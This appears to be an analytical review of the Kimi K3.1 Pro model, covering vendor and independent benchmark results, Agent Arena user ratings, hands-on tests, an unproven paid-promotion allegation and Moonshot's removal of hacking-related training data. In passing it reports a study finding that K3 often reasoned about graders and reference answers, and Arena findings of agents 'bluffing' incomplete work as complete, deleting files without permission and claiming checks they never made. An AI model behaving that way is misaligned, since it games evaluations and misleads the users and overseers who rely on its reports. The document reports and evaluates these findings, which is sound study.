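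Small leads are therefore weak evidence. K3.1 Pro's 0.6-point lead over Opus on Agents' Last Exam could easily disappear with another harness or another run, and so could Opus's 0.7-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis put K3.1 Pro ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. K3.1 Pro's 5.4-point lead on SWE Marathon looks more reliable, but that test has few tasks, according to Tabbit. If it had 50, the lead would amount to fewer than three tasks. The large deficits on Program Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science are much harder to explain by the way Moonshot ran the tests.

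### Progress since K3

Moonshot claims gains in every domain. Readers can partly check this against the K3 scores Moonshot published in July, which appear in its model card and on the NVIDIA and Tabbit pages.

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| BabyVision with Python | 85.7 | 95.4 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| MMMU-Pro with tools | 83.4 | 90.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | 55.95 | 61.2 |
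| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| OfficeQA Pro (v2 for K3.1 Pro) | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| PostTrainBench | 36.6 | 36.5 |

Most scores rose by between four and ten points. BabyVision, which tests basic visual skills that small children have, had the largest proportional drop in wrong answers, from 14.3% to 4.6%. PostTrainBench did not improve and OfficeQA stayed flat, but several of these benchmarks changed version between July and October, and the newer versions may be harder, so the flat results could hide some progress.

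The most striking improvement in the press coverage was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where 新智元 reports that the score rose from 13% to 65.7%. However, the 13% is Artificial Analysis's score for K3, while the 65.7% is Moonshot's own score for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's earlier K3 score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is not a comparable baseline either, because version 4.0 is a different and evidently much harder test.

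The strict scoring that Moonshot describes may partly explain why K3.1 Pro improved so much on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but by only about five points on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 12% of such tasks (0.9²⁰), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 67%. A fairly small gain in reliability can therefore produce a much larger gain in the score. Real tasks don't follow this calculation exactly, because a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

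Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to think about how its work will be scored. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, looked for this in K3 in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. It searched the records of test runs for passages where a model mentioned the grader or a reference solution, or reasoned about how the test was created. K3 did so in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and none for Grok 4.5. All the models used the same harness at the highest reasoning setting.

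K3 sometimes spent a long time trying to infer what the test's writer wanted. A model that puts its effort into guessing a hidden answer key may do better on benchmarks than on jobs that have none, although guessing a person's intentions is also useful in ordinary work, and mentioning a grader isn't cheating. These results are for K3. K3.1 Pro has had much more training on scored tasks, which might have strengthened the habit, though Moonshot's checks on its training environments might have reduced it. Repeating LatchBio's analysis on K3.1 Pro would help to settle this.

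### The in-house tests

Moonshot wrote several of the tests itself, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks in them. A company that writes its own test can unintentionally choose the kinds of task its model was trained on most. Its engineers also see the scores throughout development and may keep whichever changes raise them.

Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon tests work in many fields of engineering that requires a long series of steps and tools. GPT-6 Astra came first, 5.3 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, which finished slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 (58.8) and Opus 5.5 (58.5). Moonshot could easily have favoured its own model here, so a rival's lead is more believable than a win for K3.1 Pro would have been.

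On the older Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3.1 Pro scored 77.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.1. The table has no scores for closed models on this test. The improvement over K3 is also smaller when both results come from the same harness. K3 scored 73.7 in Claude Code, so K3.1 Pro leads it by 3.4 points if Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro there too.

Moonshot also has in-house finance tests, which cover financial modelling, research and running a business. 字母榜 separately reports a score of 58.6 on a test called Frontier Finance but gives no rival's score, so it is hard to tell whether that is a good result. OfficeQA Pro v2 is better evidence of financial ability, despite the doubts about its zero marks.

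Moonshot tested for hallucination with questions intended to lead a model into error. It split each answer into separate claims and counted the false ones. The share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot warns that the questions were deliberately difficult and that these are not everyday error rates. Someone who asks K3.1 Pro to summarize a well-known novel should not expect one claim in twelve to be wrong. The test is more useful for comparing the two models than for predicting errors in use. The fall of nearly two-thirds would be a large improvement if other testers found the same.

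However, a model can lower its rate of false claims without knowing more, simply by adding safe claims. If an answer has two false claims out of ten, adding ten obvious truths halves the rate from 20% to 10%, but the two errors remain. A model can also lower its rate by saying less about the difficult part of a question. Judging how much of the fall reflects better knowledge would also require the number of claims per answer and the share of questions each model declined to answer.

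### The walking simulator

Moonshot's most detailed example of long-running agent work is an in-house project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking. K3.1 Pro started from human-atlas, an open-source anatomical model with 296 skeletal parts, including cartilage, and 402 muscle parts. It had to simulate how the body moves and train a controller, the program that makes the simulated body walk. It also built the software for training and testing the controller.

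The work took 167 assignments, which Moonshot calls missions, and 420 reviews. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds. After each experiment, K3.1 Pro studied the results to look for the cause of the failure and revised the controller. The simulated person eventually walked for 11.2 seconds with alternating strides.

The arms were moving badly, and K3.1 Pro first tried to fix this by "reward shaping", which means adjusting what the controller earns points for in training. When that failed, it examined the simulator instead, using open-loop probes. It sent fixed commands to the body and watched how the body responded, without letting the controller react. Maier adds that over the course of the project, K3.1 Pro found and corrected 36 errors in the calculation of the shoulder muscles' moment arms, the distances that determine how much turning force a muscle's pull exerts on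 a joint. With wrong values, even a good controller would move the arms badly.

An engineer would recognise this as sensible troubleshooting, and a model that kept adjusting the reward could have wasted days. But Maier is right to call the project an anecdote rather than a measurement. Moonshot chose the project, and the launch post gives neither a success rate over repeated attempts nor another model's result on the same project. To measure this, Moonshot could give K3.1 Pro and several rival models the same starting files and budget, run each 20 times, and report how many of the simulated people could walk.

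## Independent benchmark tests by Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro while the model was available only through Moonshot's own service, and published its first results on launch day. The firm runs every model itself under the same conditions, so its scores are easier to compare than those in Moonshot's table, which come from several sources.

### How the Intelligence Index works

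The firm's main score is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. K3.1 Pro's first score came from version 4.3.2, which had ten parts. Artificial Analysis lists their weights in the version history on its methodology page.

| Evaluation | Weight | Who created it | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Artificial Analysis | Produce spreadsheets, presentations and other files for long business projects |
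| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Artificial Analysis | Answer factual questions, or admit that it doesn't know |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | OpenAI | Do work tasks from 44 occupations |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers | Complete tasks at the command line |
| SciCode | 10% | Academic researchers | Write Python code for scientific problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Answer very hard academic questions |
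| GDP.pdf | 10% | Surge AI | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| CritPt | 10% | A group of physicists | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Zapier | Carry out office workflows across several business programs |
| AA-LCR | 5% | Artificial Analysis | Reason across several long documents |

Outside groups created seven of the ten benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis runs them all. For CritPt, it sends the models' answers to the test creators' grading server.

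Most of the scores are percentages, such as the share of tasks a model gets right on its first attempt, but AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA produce Elo scores. Judges choose the better of two models' work on the same task, and a statistical method turns thousands of these choices into ratings. AA-Briefcase also checks the work against a list of requirements. The firm converts an AA-Briefcase rating for the index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. K3.1 Pro's rating of 1,672, from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, becomes 0.586. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so this adds 8.8 points to the model's index score.

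The judges are AI models, and they grade tests that make up 65% of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is the only judge for tests that make up 40% of the index. On Humanity's Last Exam, it only has to decide whether an answer matches the official one, which leaves little room for bias. Choosing the better of two business reports is more subjective, so Artificial Analysis divides that work among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If judges tend to prefer work from their own company's models, this slightly disadvantages K3.1 Pro, because none of the judges are Moonshot models.

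A company can train its model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. A private set of AutomationBench tasks added another 5% later that month. Testing a model through its maker's API still sends the questions to that company's servers, but the answers stay with the tester.

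### The October ranking

| Place | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| 2= | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 |
| 2= | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 |
| 5= | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| 5= | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| 5= | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder (Schock, 2026). Willison wrote on launch day that it was behind only Opus 5.5, which leaves out the other two. Muse Wonder had no public API yet (송, 2026), so someone choosing a model to use could reasonably ignore it, but K3.1 Pro would still be third at best because Sonnet 5.5 also ranked higher.

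### Changes since K3

K3 scored 44 on the same version of the index, 11 points lower than K3.1 Pro. The table below breaks down the difference using the changes that Franzen reports, with older figures for GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase from Artificial Analysis' page on K3. The last column multiplies each change by the test's weight, and assumes that the firm converts GDPval-AA ratings the same way as AA-Briefcase ratings.

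| Evaluation | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13% | 67% | 5.4 |
| GDPval-AA | 1,534 Elo | 1,846 Elo | 1.6 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,496 Elo | 1,672 Elo | 1.3 |
| GDP.pdf | 22% | 31% | 0.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 58% | 73% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% | 0.5 |
| CritPt | 23% | 25% | 0.2 |
| SciCode | 59% | 61% | 0.2 |

These come to 10.9 points, almost exactly the total rise, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for half of it. The other large gains are also on tests of practical work. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 312 points on GDPval-AA means that judges would prefer K3.1 Pro's work to K3's about 86% of the time. Scores on the academic tests hardly changed. Franzen concludes that the model improved more at carrying out tasks than at reasoning in general, as one would expect from reinforcement learning that concentrated on such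 tasks.

K3 scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench, down from 85.0% on the previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis lists both scores without explaining the drop. It runs each of the 66 tasks in the newer version three times, so K3 passed 25 of 198 attempts and K3.1 Pro passed 133.

At least three things changed between the two versions. The tasks are different and probably much harder. Artificial Analysis also switched the harness from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent, and it now applies each task's own time limit, where it used to allow at least two hours. In July, it reported that K3 took nearly an hour on average for each AA-Briefcase task, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. Shorter limits could therefore have cut off attempts that K3 would have completed.

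Some evidence suggests that the harness played a part. K3 scored only 8.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which also uses mini-swe-agent, but 43.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, a hard coding test that the firm runs in its own harness. Moonshot had warned that K3 could become unstable in a harness that didn't return its earlier reasoning. However, most open-weight models scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so the tasks may have been too hard for K3. Running K3 again in Claude Code with a two-hour limit would help separate these explanations.

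Artificial Analysis's change of Terminal-Bench version affects K3.1 Pro's measured improvement over K3, but not how good it is now. K3 had only 15 percentage points left to gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, worth 1.5 points on the index. If the firm had kept that version, K3.1 Pro would have scored at most about seven points above K3 on the index. Moonshot's own score for K3.1 Pro, from a different harness, is within two points of Artificial Analysis's.

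### Hallucination

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25% (10 out of 40).

At low reasoning effort, K3 answered 42.4% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 77%, according to Artificial Analysis, so it answered about 44% of all questions incorrectly.

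In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro made far fewer false claims than K3. The Intelligence Index gives little sign of a similar change. The eight tests in the table above account for 10.9 of the 11 points, leaving almost nothing for AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR combined. The hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so a fall of 20 percentage points would add one point to the index. Rounding could hide an improvement of about that size. A much larger one is unlikely, unless K3.1 Pro also answered fewer questions correctly or did worse on long documents.

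The two results are consistent because the tests measure different things. A model can make fewer false claims in long answers and still guess just as often on single-fact questions it can't answer reliably.

### Scores from different dates

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. By October, K3's score had fallen to 44 because the firm had replaced several of the tests, not because the model had become worse.

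The July score came from version 4.1 of the index. In September, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and 22% on GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3 scored 85.0% on the old version and 12.6% on the new one, which lowered its index score by 7.2 points.

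Elo scores can change even when the test stays the same, because only the differences between them are meaningful and Artificial Analysis has to fix one point on the scale. K3's GDPval-AA rating was 1,668 in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and 1,534 in October, after the firm had moved to a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Subtracting K3's July rating from K3.1 Pro's October rating would understate the gain as 178 points instead of 312.

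On 27 October, within four days of K3.1 Pro's score of 55, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 46. Opus 5.5 stayed first with 58, so its lead over K3.1 Pro grew from three points to 12. GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, while Gemini 4 Argon fell to 50. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth, so K3.1 Pro ranked seventh at best.

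Version 5 has nine parts. The firm removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam, and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. It added FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and a revised exam called HLE-Diamond. It also replaced CritPt with a harder selection of corrected questions. Several of these changes hurt K3.1 Pro, which had been third on GDPval-AA and ahead of Opus on GDP.pdf but is far behind on most of the new tests.

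EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that the model "scored about 46 to 47 and at times ranked fourth overall". This combines two versions of the index, since the model ranked fourth on the version where it scored 55. The rise from 46 to 47 may be due to a change in November, when Artificial Analysis regraded every model's CritPt answers with a more reliable method. CritPt has a weight of 10%, so a few more answers marked correct could have raised K3.1 Pro's total from just under 46.5 to just over.

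In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) deals with this problem by recording the version and date with every score and keeping the two versions apart. Raschka also notes that the firm freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the index when it first adds a model, but the rating on its website may change later. Recalculating an index score from the published results can therefore give a slightly different number.

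### Strengths and weaknesses by type of task

K3.1 Pro performs best on office work. On AutomationBench-AA, a model might have to find a customer's complaint in one program, update the record in another and notify a colleague in a third. It gets no marks for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. K3.1 Pro scored 73%, compared with 70% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for the leader, Gemini 4 Argon. On GDPval-AA, it was 20 Elo points behind Opus, so judges would prefer Opus's work about 53% of the time.

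AA-Briefcase tests models on longer projects with thousands of source files. K3.1 Pro, rated 1,672, is effectively tied with Fable 5.1, rated 1,669, because each rating has a margin of error of about ten points. Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1,812, which on the usual rating scale means judges would choose its work over K3.1 Pro's about 69% of the time.

K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but its lead of three percentage points over Sonnet 5.5 amounts to only about two of the 66 tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 is a stricter test, in which an agent changes the code of a real open-source project and the grading estimates whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Artificial Analysis named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weight model on this test, with 28%, so K3.1 Pro presumably scored no higher. K3.1 Pro may fall short by writing code that passes every automatic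 test but is too messy for a maintainer to accept.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's clearest weakness is science and academic knowledge. The table shows scores, in per cent, for the four tests in version 5 on which it trails most clearly.

| Evaluation | Weight | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34 | 59 | 63 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 28 or less | 46 | 42 |
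| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37 | 68 | 64 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 45 | 61 | 72 |

These four tests make up half of the index and account for at least 11 points of the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus. The two models score about the same on the other half.

The Terminal-Bench-Science results also suggest that Moonshot reported the model's weak spots honestly. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro, Opus and GPT-6 Astra each four to five points lower than Moonshot did, so the gaps between the models are almost the same in both sets of results.

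K3.1 Pro more likely fell behind in version 5 because it is weaker in the subjects covered by Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond than because it lost an advantage from training on public questions. Those two tests account for almost seven of the 12 points, and both are public. The firm did raise the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%, which would hurt a model that had trained on public questions, but K3.1 Pro does well on AA-Briefcase, which is private.

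### How scoring rules change a result

Moonshot AI reports 85.7 for K3.1 Pro on GDP.pdf, while Artificial Analysis reports 31%. Both use the same set of documents and questions. The 100 tasks have an average of about 13 criteria each. An answer about an insurance policy, for example, might have to give the right payout, mention an exclusion and cite a footnote. Artificial Analysis counts an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, so a model that met 12 out of 13 on every task would score zero.

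Moonshot's figure is probably the average share of criteria met, which would make the two results consistent. If 31 of the 100 answers are perfect, the other 69 need to meet about 79% of their criteria, or roughly ten out of 13, to bring the average to 85.7%. The average is more useful to someone who will check and complete the model's draft, and the stricter score to someone who wants to use the answer as it is. A score of 31% is good under the strict rule. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis, and Opus 5.5 scored 26%.

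There are smaller differences too. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original PDF to each company's API, where the company's own software reads it. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and sends it with pictures of the pages, so that differences in PDF software don't affect the scores. It also uses a different judge and warns against comparing its results with Surge's.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Moonshot reports 70.0% with tools and Artificial Analysis reports 52% without them. Tools let a model look up an obscure fact or run a long calculation as a program, instead of relying only on its training and reasoning. A score with tools also depends on the quality of the search engine, and the tester has to keep the model from finding copies of the questions and answers online. Artificial Analysis also leaves out the questions with pictures, which reduces the exam from 2,500 questions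 to 2,158.

K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, its third score on nearly the same material. The exam's creators produced this 1,000-question version by removing or correcting faulty questions. Opus 5.5 scored higher on it than on the original, 68% compared with 61%, while K3.1 Pro scored 15 percentage points lower and K3 scored 20 points lower.

The new balance of questions may explain part of this. Half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge and half tests reasoning, and even the best models do worse on knowledge. Opus scored 58% on knowledge and 78% on reasoning. Reinforcement learning on practical tasks adds few facts to a model, so K3.1 Pro's gap may be larger. The 272 questions with pictures could also have lowered its score, though it did well on Moonshot's visual tests. Some original questions and their answers may also have entered the Kimi models' training data, which would have helped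 less once the creators had corrected them. Comparing K3.1 Pro's answers on the unchanged and corrected questions would test this directly.

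## Evidence from people using the model

The best evidence of how well K3.1 Pro handles requests from people at work comes from Agent Arena, a ranking run by Arena, a company that lets the public use AI models on its website and compares their performance. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a scoring rule, whereas people at work leave out details, change their minds and judge the result by whether they can use it.

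### How Agent Arena works

A user gives an agent a job on Arena's website, such as fixing a program or turning a set of files into a report. Arena picks the model at random for each session. It doesn't reveal which model did the work, even after the user gives feedback, so a company's reputation should have little effect on the ratings.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as in a drug trial, because every model gets about the same mix of people and jobs. If users could choose, those with the hardest problems might pick Claude Opus 5.5, and its success rate would be lower because its jobs were harder.

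Arena launched the ranking in June 2026 with five signals:

- Confirmed success depends on whether the user last clicked "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
- Praise versus complaint compares the number of messages like "looks great" with the number like "this is broken".
- Steerability measures how well the agent follows the user's wishes, including corrections.
- Command reliability, which Arena calls "Bash Reliability", measures how often the agent's instructions to the command line fail through its own mistakes.
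- Tool hallucination records whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Arena redefined two of these shortly before K3.1 Pro joined on 24 October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Steerability used to measure only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score. It now covers every turn that Arena can judge. The command signal used to measure how many turns an agent took to recover from an error, so agents got no credit for avoiding errors. An AI judge now decides whether each command failed and why.

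For each signal, Arena calculates a model's net improvement:

net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome if all models handled equal shares of the sessions

If users approved 66% of one model's tasks and the average across all models was 60%, that model would get +6%. Arena adjusts for assigning some models more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. It then averages the signals to get the overall score.

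### K3.1 Pro's result

K3.1 Pro had a net improvement of +5.1% when 问舟 reported the model's result on 5 November, compared with +0.9% for K3. It ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models, which it also led in each of Arena's three categories (work, coding and chat). The result was based on more than 17,500 sessions, probably counting only those with K3.1 Pro, since Arena's agents handled about 128,000 sessions in a single week around the time the ranking began.

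| Signal | K3 | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro's place among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command reliability | −4.5% | +7.9% | 1st |
| Praise versus complaint | +1.3% | +7.7% | – |
| Steerability | – | +6.5% | 1st |
| Confirmed success | – | +3.9% | 4th |

K3.1 Pro's four scores average 6.5%. If the overall figure is a simple average of five signals, the tool hallucination score must be about −0.5%, so the model invents tools about as often as the average model.

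Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 came from command reliability, which rose by 12.4 points. That accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.2-point rise in the five-signal average, and praise versus complaint accounts for another 1.3. The other three signals together added only about 0.4, so K3.1 Pro may have gained little on confirmed success, unless its score on one of the other two fell. This fits the benchmark results, where half of the model's gain on the Intelligence Index came from a command-line test.

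Confirmed success is the most direct sign that people got what they wanted, and three other open-weight models scored higher on it. Their lead could be due to chance, because many users never click either button. If one session in ten ended with a click, 17,500 sessions would give 1,750 clicks and a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Command reliability is based on far more data. Arena's agents ran about seven commands per session in the week it analysed, and at that rate K3.1 Pro would have run well over 100,000 commands.

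Agent Arena includes many small and older models, so a leading model should easily score above average. On 20 October, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* showed Opus 5.5 at +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra at +15.15% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at +5.13%. K3.1 Pro had evidently overtaken DeepSeek's model by 5 November, but probably not by much. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different days and the average that Arena compares against rises whenever a strong model joins.

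### Why the two rankings differ

K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Intelligence Index at its release. Part of the difference between this and its Agent Arena rank arises because Agent Arena lists some models more than once, at different levels of reasoning effort, which pushes others down. Scores at the top of the Intelligence Index were also close, with five points between first place and seventh.

This can't explain the result for GPT-6 Astra, which was two points below K3.1 Pro on the index but about ten points above it on Agent Arena. The rankings measure different kinds of work. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks in the week Arena analysed, followed by research at 10.8%, planning and brainstorming at 10.6%, and work with images and video at 10.2%. The index has no brainstorming test but includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro came first.

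K3.1 Pro is far ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Moonshot's Terminal-Bench results, but the two models have similar scores on Agent Arena. Many of the jobs people bring to Agent Arena are probably easier than those on Terminal-Bench, which would help explain the difference, because two models that can both fix an ordinary web page can still differ on harder tasks.

Agent Arena also tests how a model works with a person. Arena found that users tend to hand over a whole job in their first message, then take back some control after seeing the first result. An agent that spends an hour on the wrong design may score poorly even if its code runs. In July, Moonshot conceded that K3 had a noticeably worse user experience than the best closed models, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over K3.1 Pro suggests that some of that gap remains.

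K3.1 Pro did badly on a test of judgement. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results for sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks in which coding agents have to choose between designs, spot hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code shouldn't be released. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, also near the top of the Intelligence Index, scored 16.1%, so skill at well-defined tasks apparently doesn't guarantee good judgement about which task to do.

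Inconsistency may matter too. K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks but 19th of 40 models in a test described in Toloka's *Kimi K3 solves the task once not five times in a row*. Toloka, which sells training data and evaluations, gave each model 834 business tasks five times and counted only the tasks it completed correctly every time. K3 completed 33.4%, about half its success rate on single attempts, while Claude Fable 5 kept 83% of its single-attempt rate. Someone who runs the same invoice check every morning needs it to work every time. K3.1 Pro's command reliability suggests it may be more consistent than K3, but repeating Toloka's test would show whether it is.

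On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro 24th of 69 models, down from 13th in an earlier ranking. The drop doesn't mean that the model got worse, because the index covers only coding and uses a new scale. Several of the models above K3.1 Pro, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were also new since October.

### What users' reactions miss

Users can only react to problems they notice. Suppose an agent builds a budget spreadsheet that leaves out one month's rent. The user may approve and praise it, then find the error weeks later. Arena calls one such problem "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone but presents the result as complete. It found bluffing less common than openly leaving something out, but more serious.

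Command reliability doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it can also miss failures, because a command that deletes the wrong file can run without an error. On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to look for such failures. In the first edition, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. K3.1 Pro was not included because it came out two weeks later.

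Agent Arena's score also excludes the cost of each session, which Arena calculates but reports separately. A model can therefore score well even if it uses far more tokens than its rivals. The first subscribers to try K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own apps complained about its heavy token use.

### Hands-on accounts

On launch day, Willison gave the model a favourite test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format in which code describes every shape. The model has to place the wheels, pedals and legs without seeing the picture. Willison ran the test through the API at all three levels of reasoning effort and called the drawing from the highest level "pretty solid". The bicycle had a good frame, and the pelican had a nice beak and its feet on the pedals, but both legs were on the same side of the frame.

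Willison also made new drawings with K3 for comparison, but didn't say which model did better. One picture at each setting is too few to judge by, and the test is now so well known that a company could train for it. The drawings do show that K3.1 Pro could place most of the parts correctly from a one-line request.

By contrast, a user who made the same kind of request in Moonshot's own product waited an hour and 47 minutes for the drawing and used 87% of their five-hour allowance, according to 数智奔流's *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site DoNews. This is probably because the model can do much more work there than in a single API request. It can divide the job among copies of itself, called sub-agents, and revise its work several times.

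数智奔流 also tested the Kimi desktop app with a Pro subscription. Five creative tasks used about 25.5% of the monthly allowance, so a subscriber could do roughly 20 such tasks a month. 虎嗅 reported that when one subscriber asked for a review of a software project's architecture, the model started five sub-agents and used up the five-hour allowance in under 20 minutes.

Moonshot confirmed the problem behind the last complaint, which would otherwise be weak evidence because it was anonymous. On 26 October the company apologised for "unnecessary" use of allowances, restored part of them and said it was reducing needless sub-agent calls and overlong output. 数智奔流 finished the desktop test the next day, so some of the five tasks may have run before the changes took effect.

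### The paid-influencer allegation

On 24 October, an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot had offered to pay influencers outside China to promote Kimi and had asked them not to label their posts as paid partnerships. Franzen linked to the post that day and described the claim as an "alleged paid influencer scandal". Moonshot had not responded by 30 October, according to 虎嗅.

虎嗅 gives two versions of the accusation. The article says that Moonshot asked for the payments not to be labelled, which would be a request to deceive readers. The summary above it says only that Moonshot didn't require a label.

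The allegation remains unproven in either version. Elshayib's post shows that someone made the accusation publicly, and Moonshot left it unanswered for at least six days. Companies often ignore accusations on social media, so Moonshot's silence isn't an admission. Proof would require something like a contract, a payment record or confirmation from influencers who took the money. Even that would not show which of the many enthusiastic posts about K3.1 Pro were paid for, or that their writers were wrong about the model.

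The possibility of secretly paid posts still makes praise on social media less informative, because readers who can't tell paid posts from honest ones have to discount them all. Suppose 60% of honest posts about a good model are enthusiastic, compared with 20% for a mediocre one. An enthusiastic post is then three times as likely for a good model as for a mediocre one. If a third of all posts are paid for and always enthusiastic, the proportions become 73% and 47%, and an enthusiastic post is only about 1.6 times as likely for the good model.

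Hidden payments would have much less effect on Agent Arena, where a paid promoter would get a random model and wouldn't be told which one it was. Willison's test is also easier to trust than general praise. Willison published the exact command and the drawings, so anyone with API access can repeat it. But a request and its result aren't enough on their own, because a paid promoter could run the same request ten times and post only the best picture.

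## The reduction of hacking ability and the tests of it

Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model worse at hacking. It also published a comparison with a version trained with that material left in, which AI companies rarely do. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than the model it replaced, though probably a little worse than it would have been without the removal.

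### Where the ability came from

Moonshot's test concerns exploits, which are working methods of attacking through a software flaw. Many flaws only make a program crash, but an exploit does something worse, and the most serious ones let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

Moonshot AI found that the model got steadily better at finding flaws and building exploits with more post-training. It traced this to some security material in the general data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and RL, and to security tasks among the RL tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding and debugging tasks.

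Maier's view that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is only partly right, since somebody must have put security tasks into the RL mix. But Moonshot was training on hundreds of domains, and a collection of coding problems can easily include some about security without anyone intending to teach the model to hack.

The mention of mid-training also implies that K3.1 Pro either went through more mid-training after July or was built from an earlier version of K3. K3's weights were final in July, so leaving material out of a stage that K3 had already completed would have changed nothing. Extra mid-training would also have let the new sparse-attention layers adapt.

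### The comparison

The test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit inside a sealed environment. Constantin gives the results for four models. The last column is inferred from the percentages, as explained below.

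| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the removal, the score would have been 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's. The removal lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

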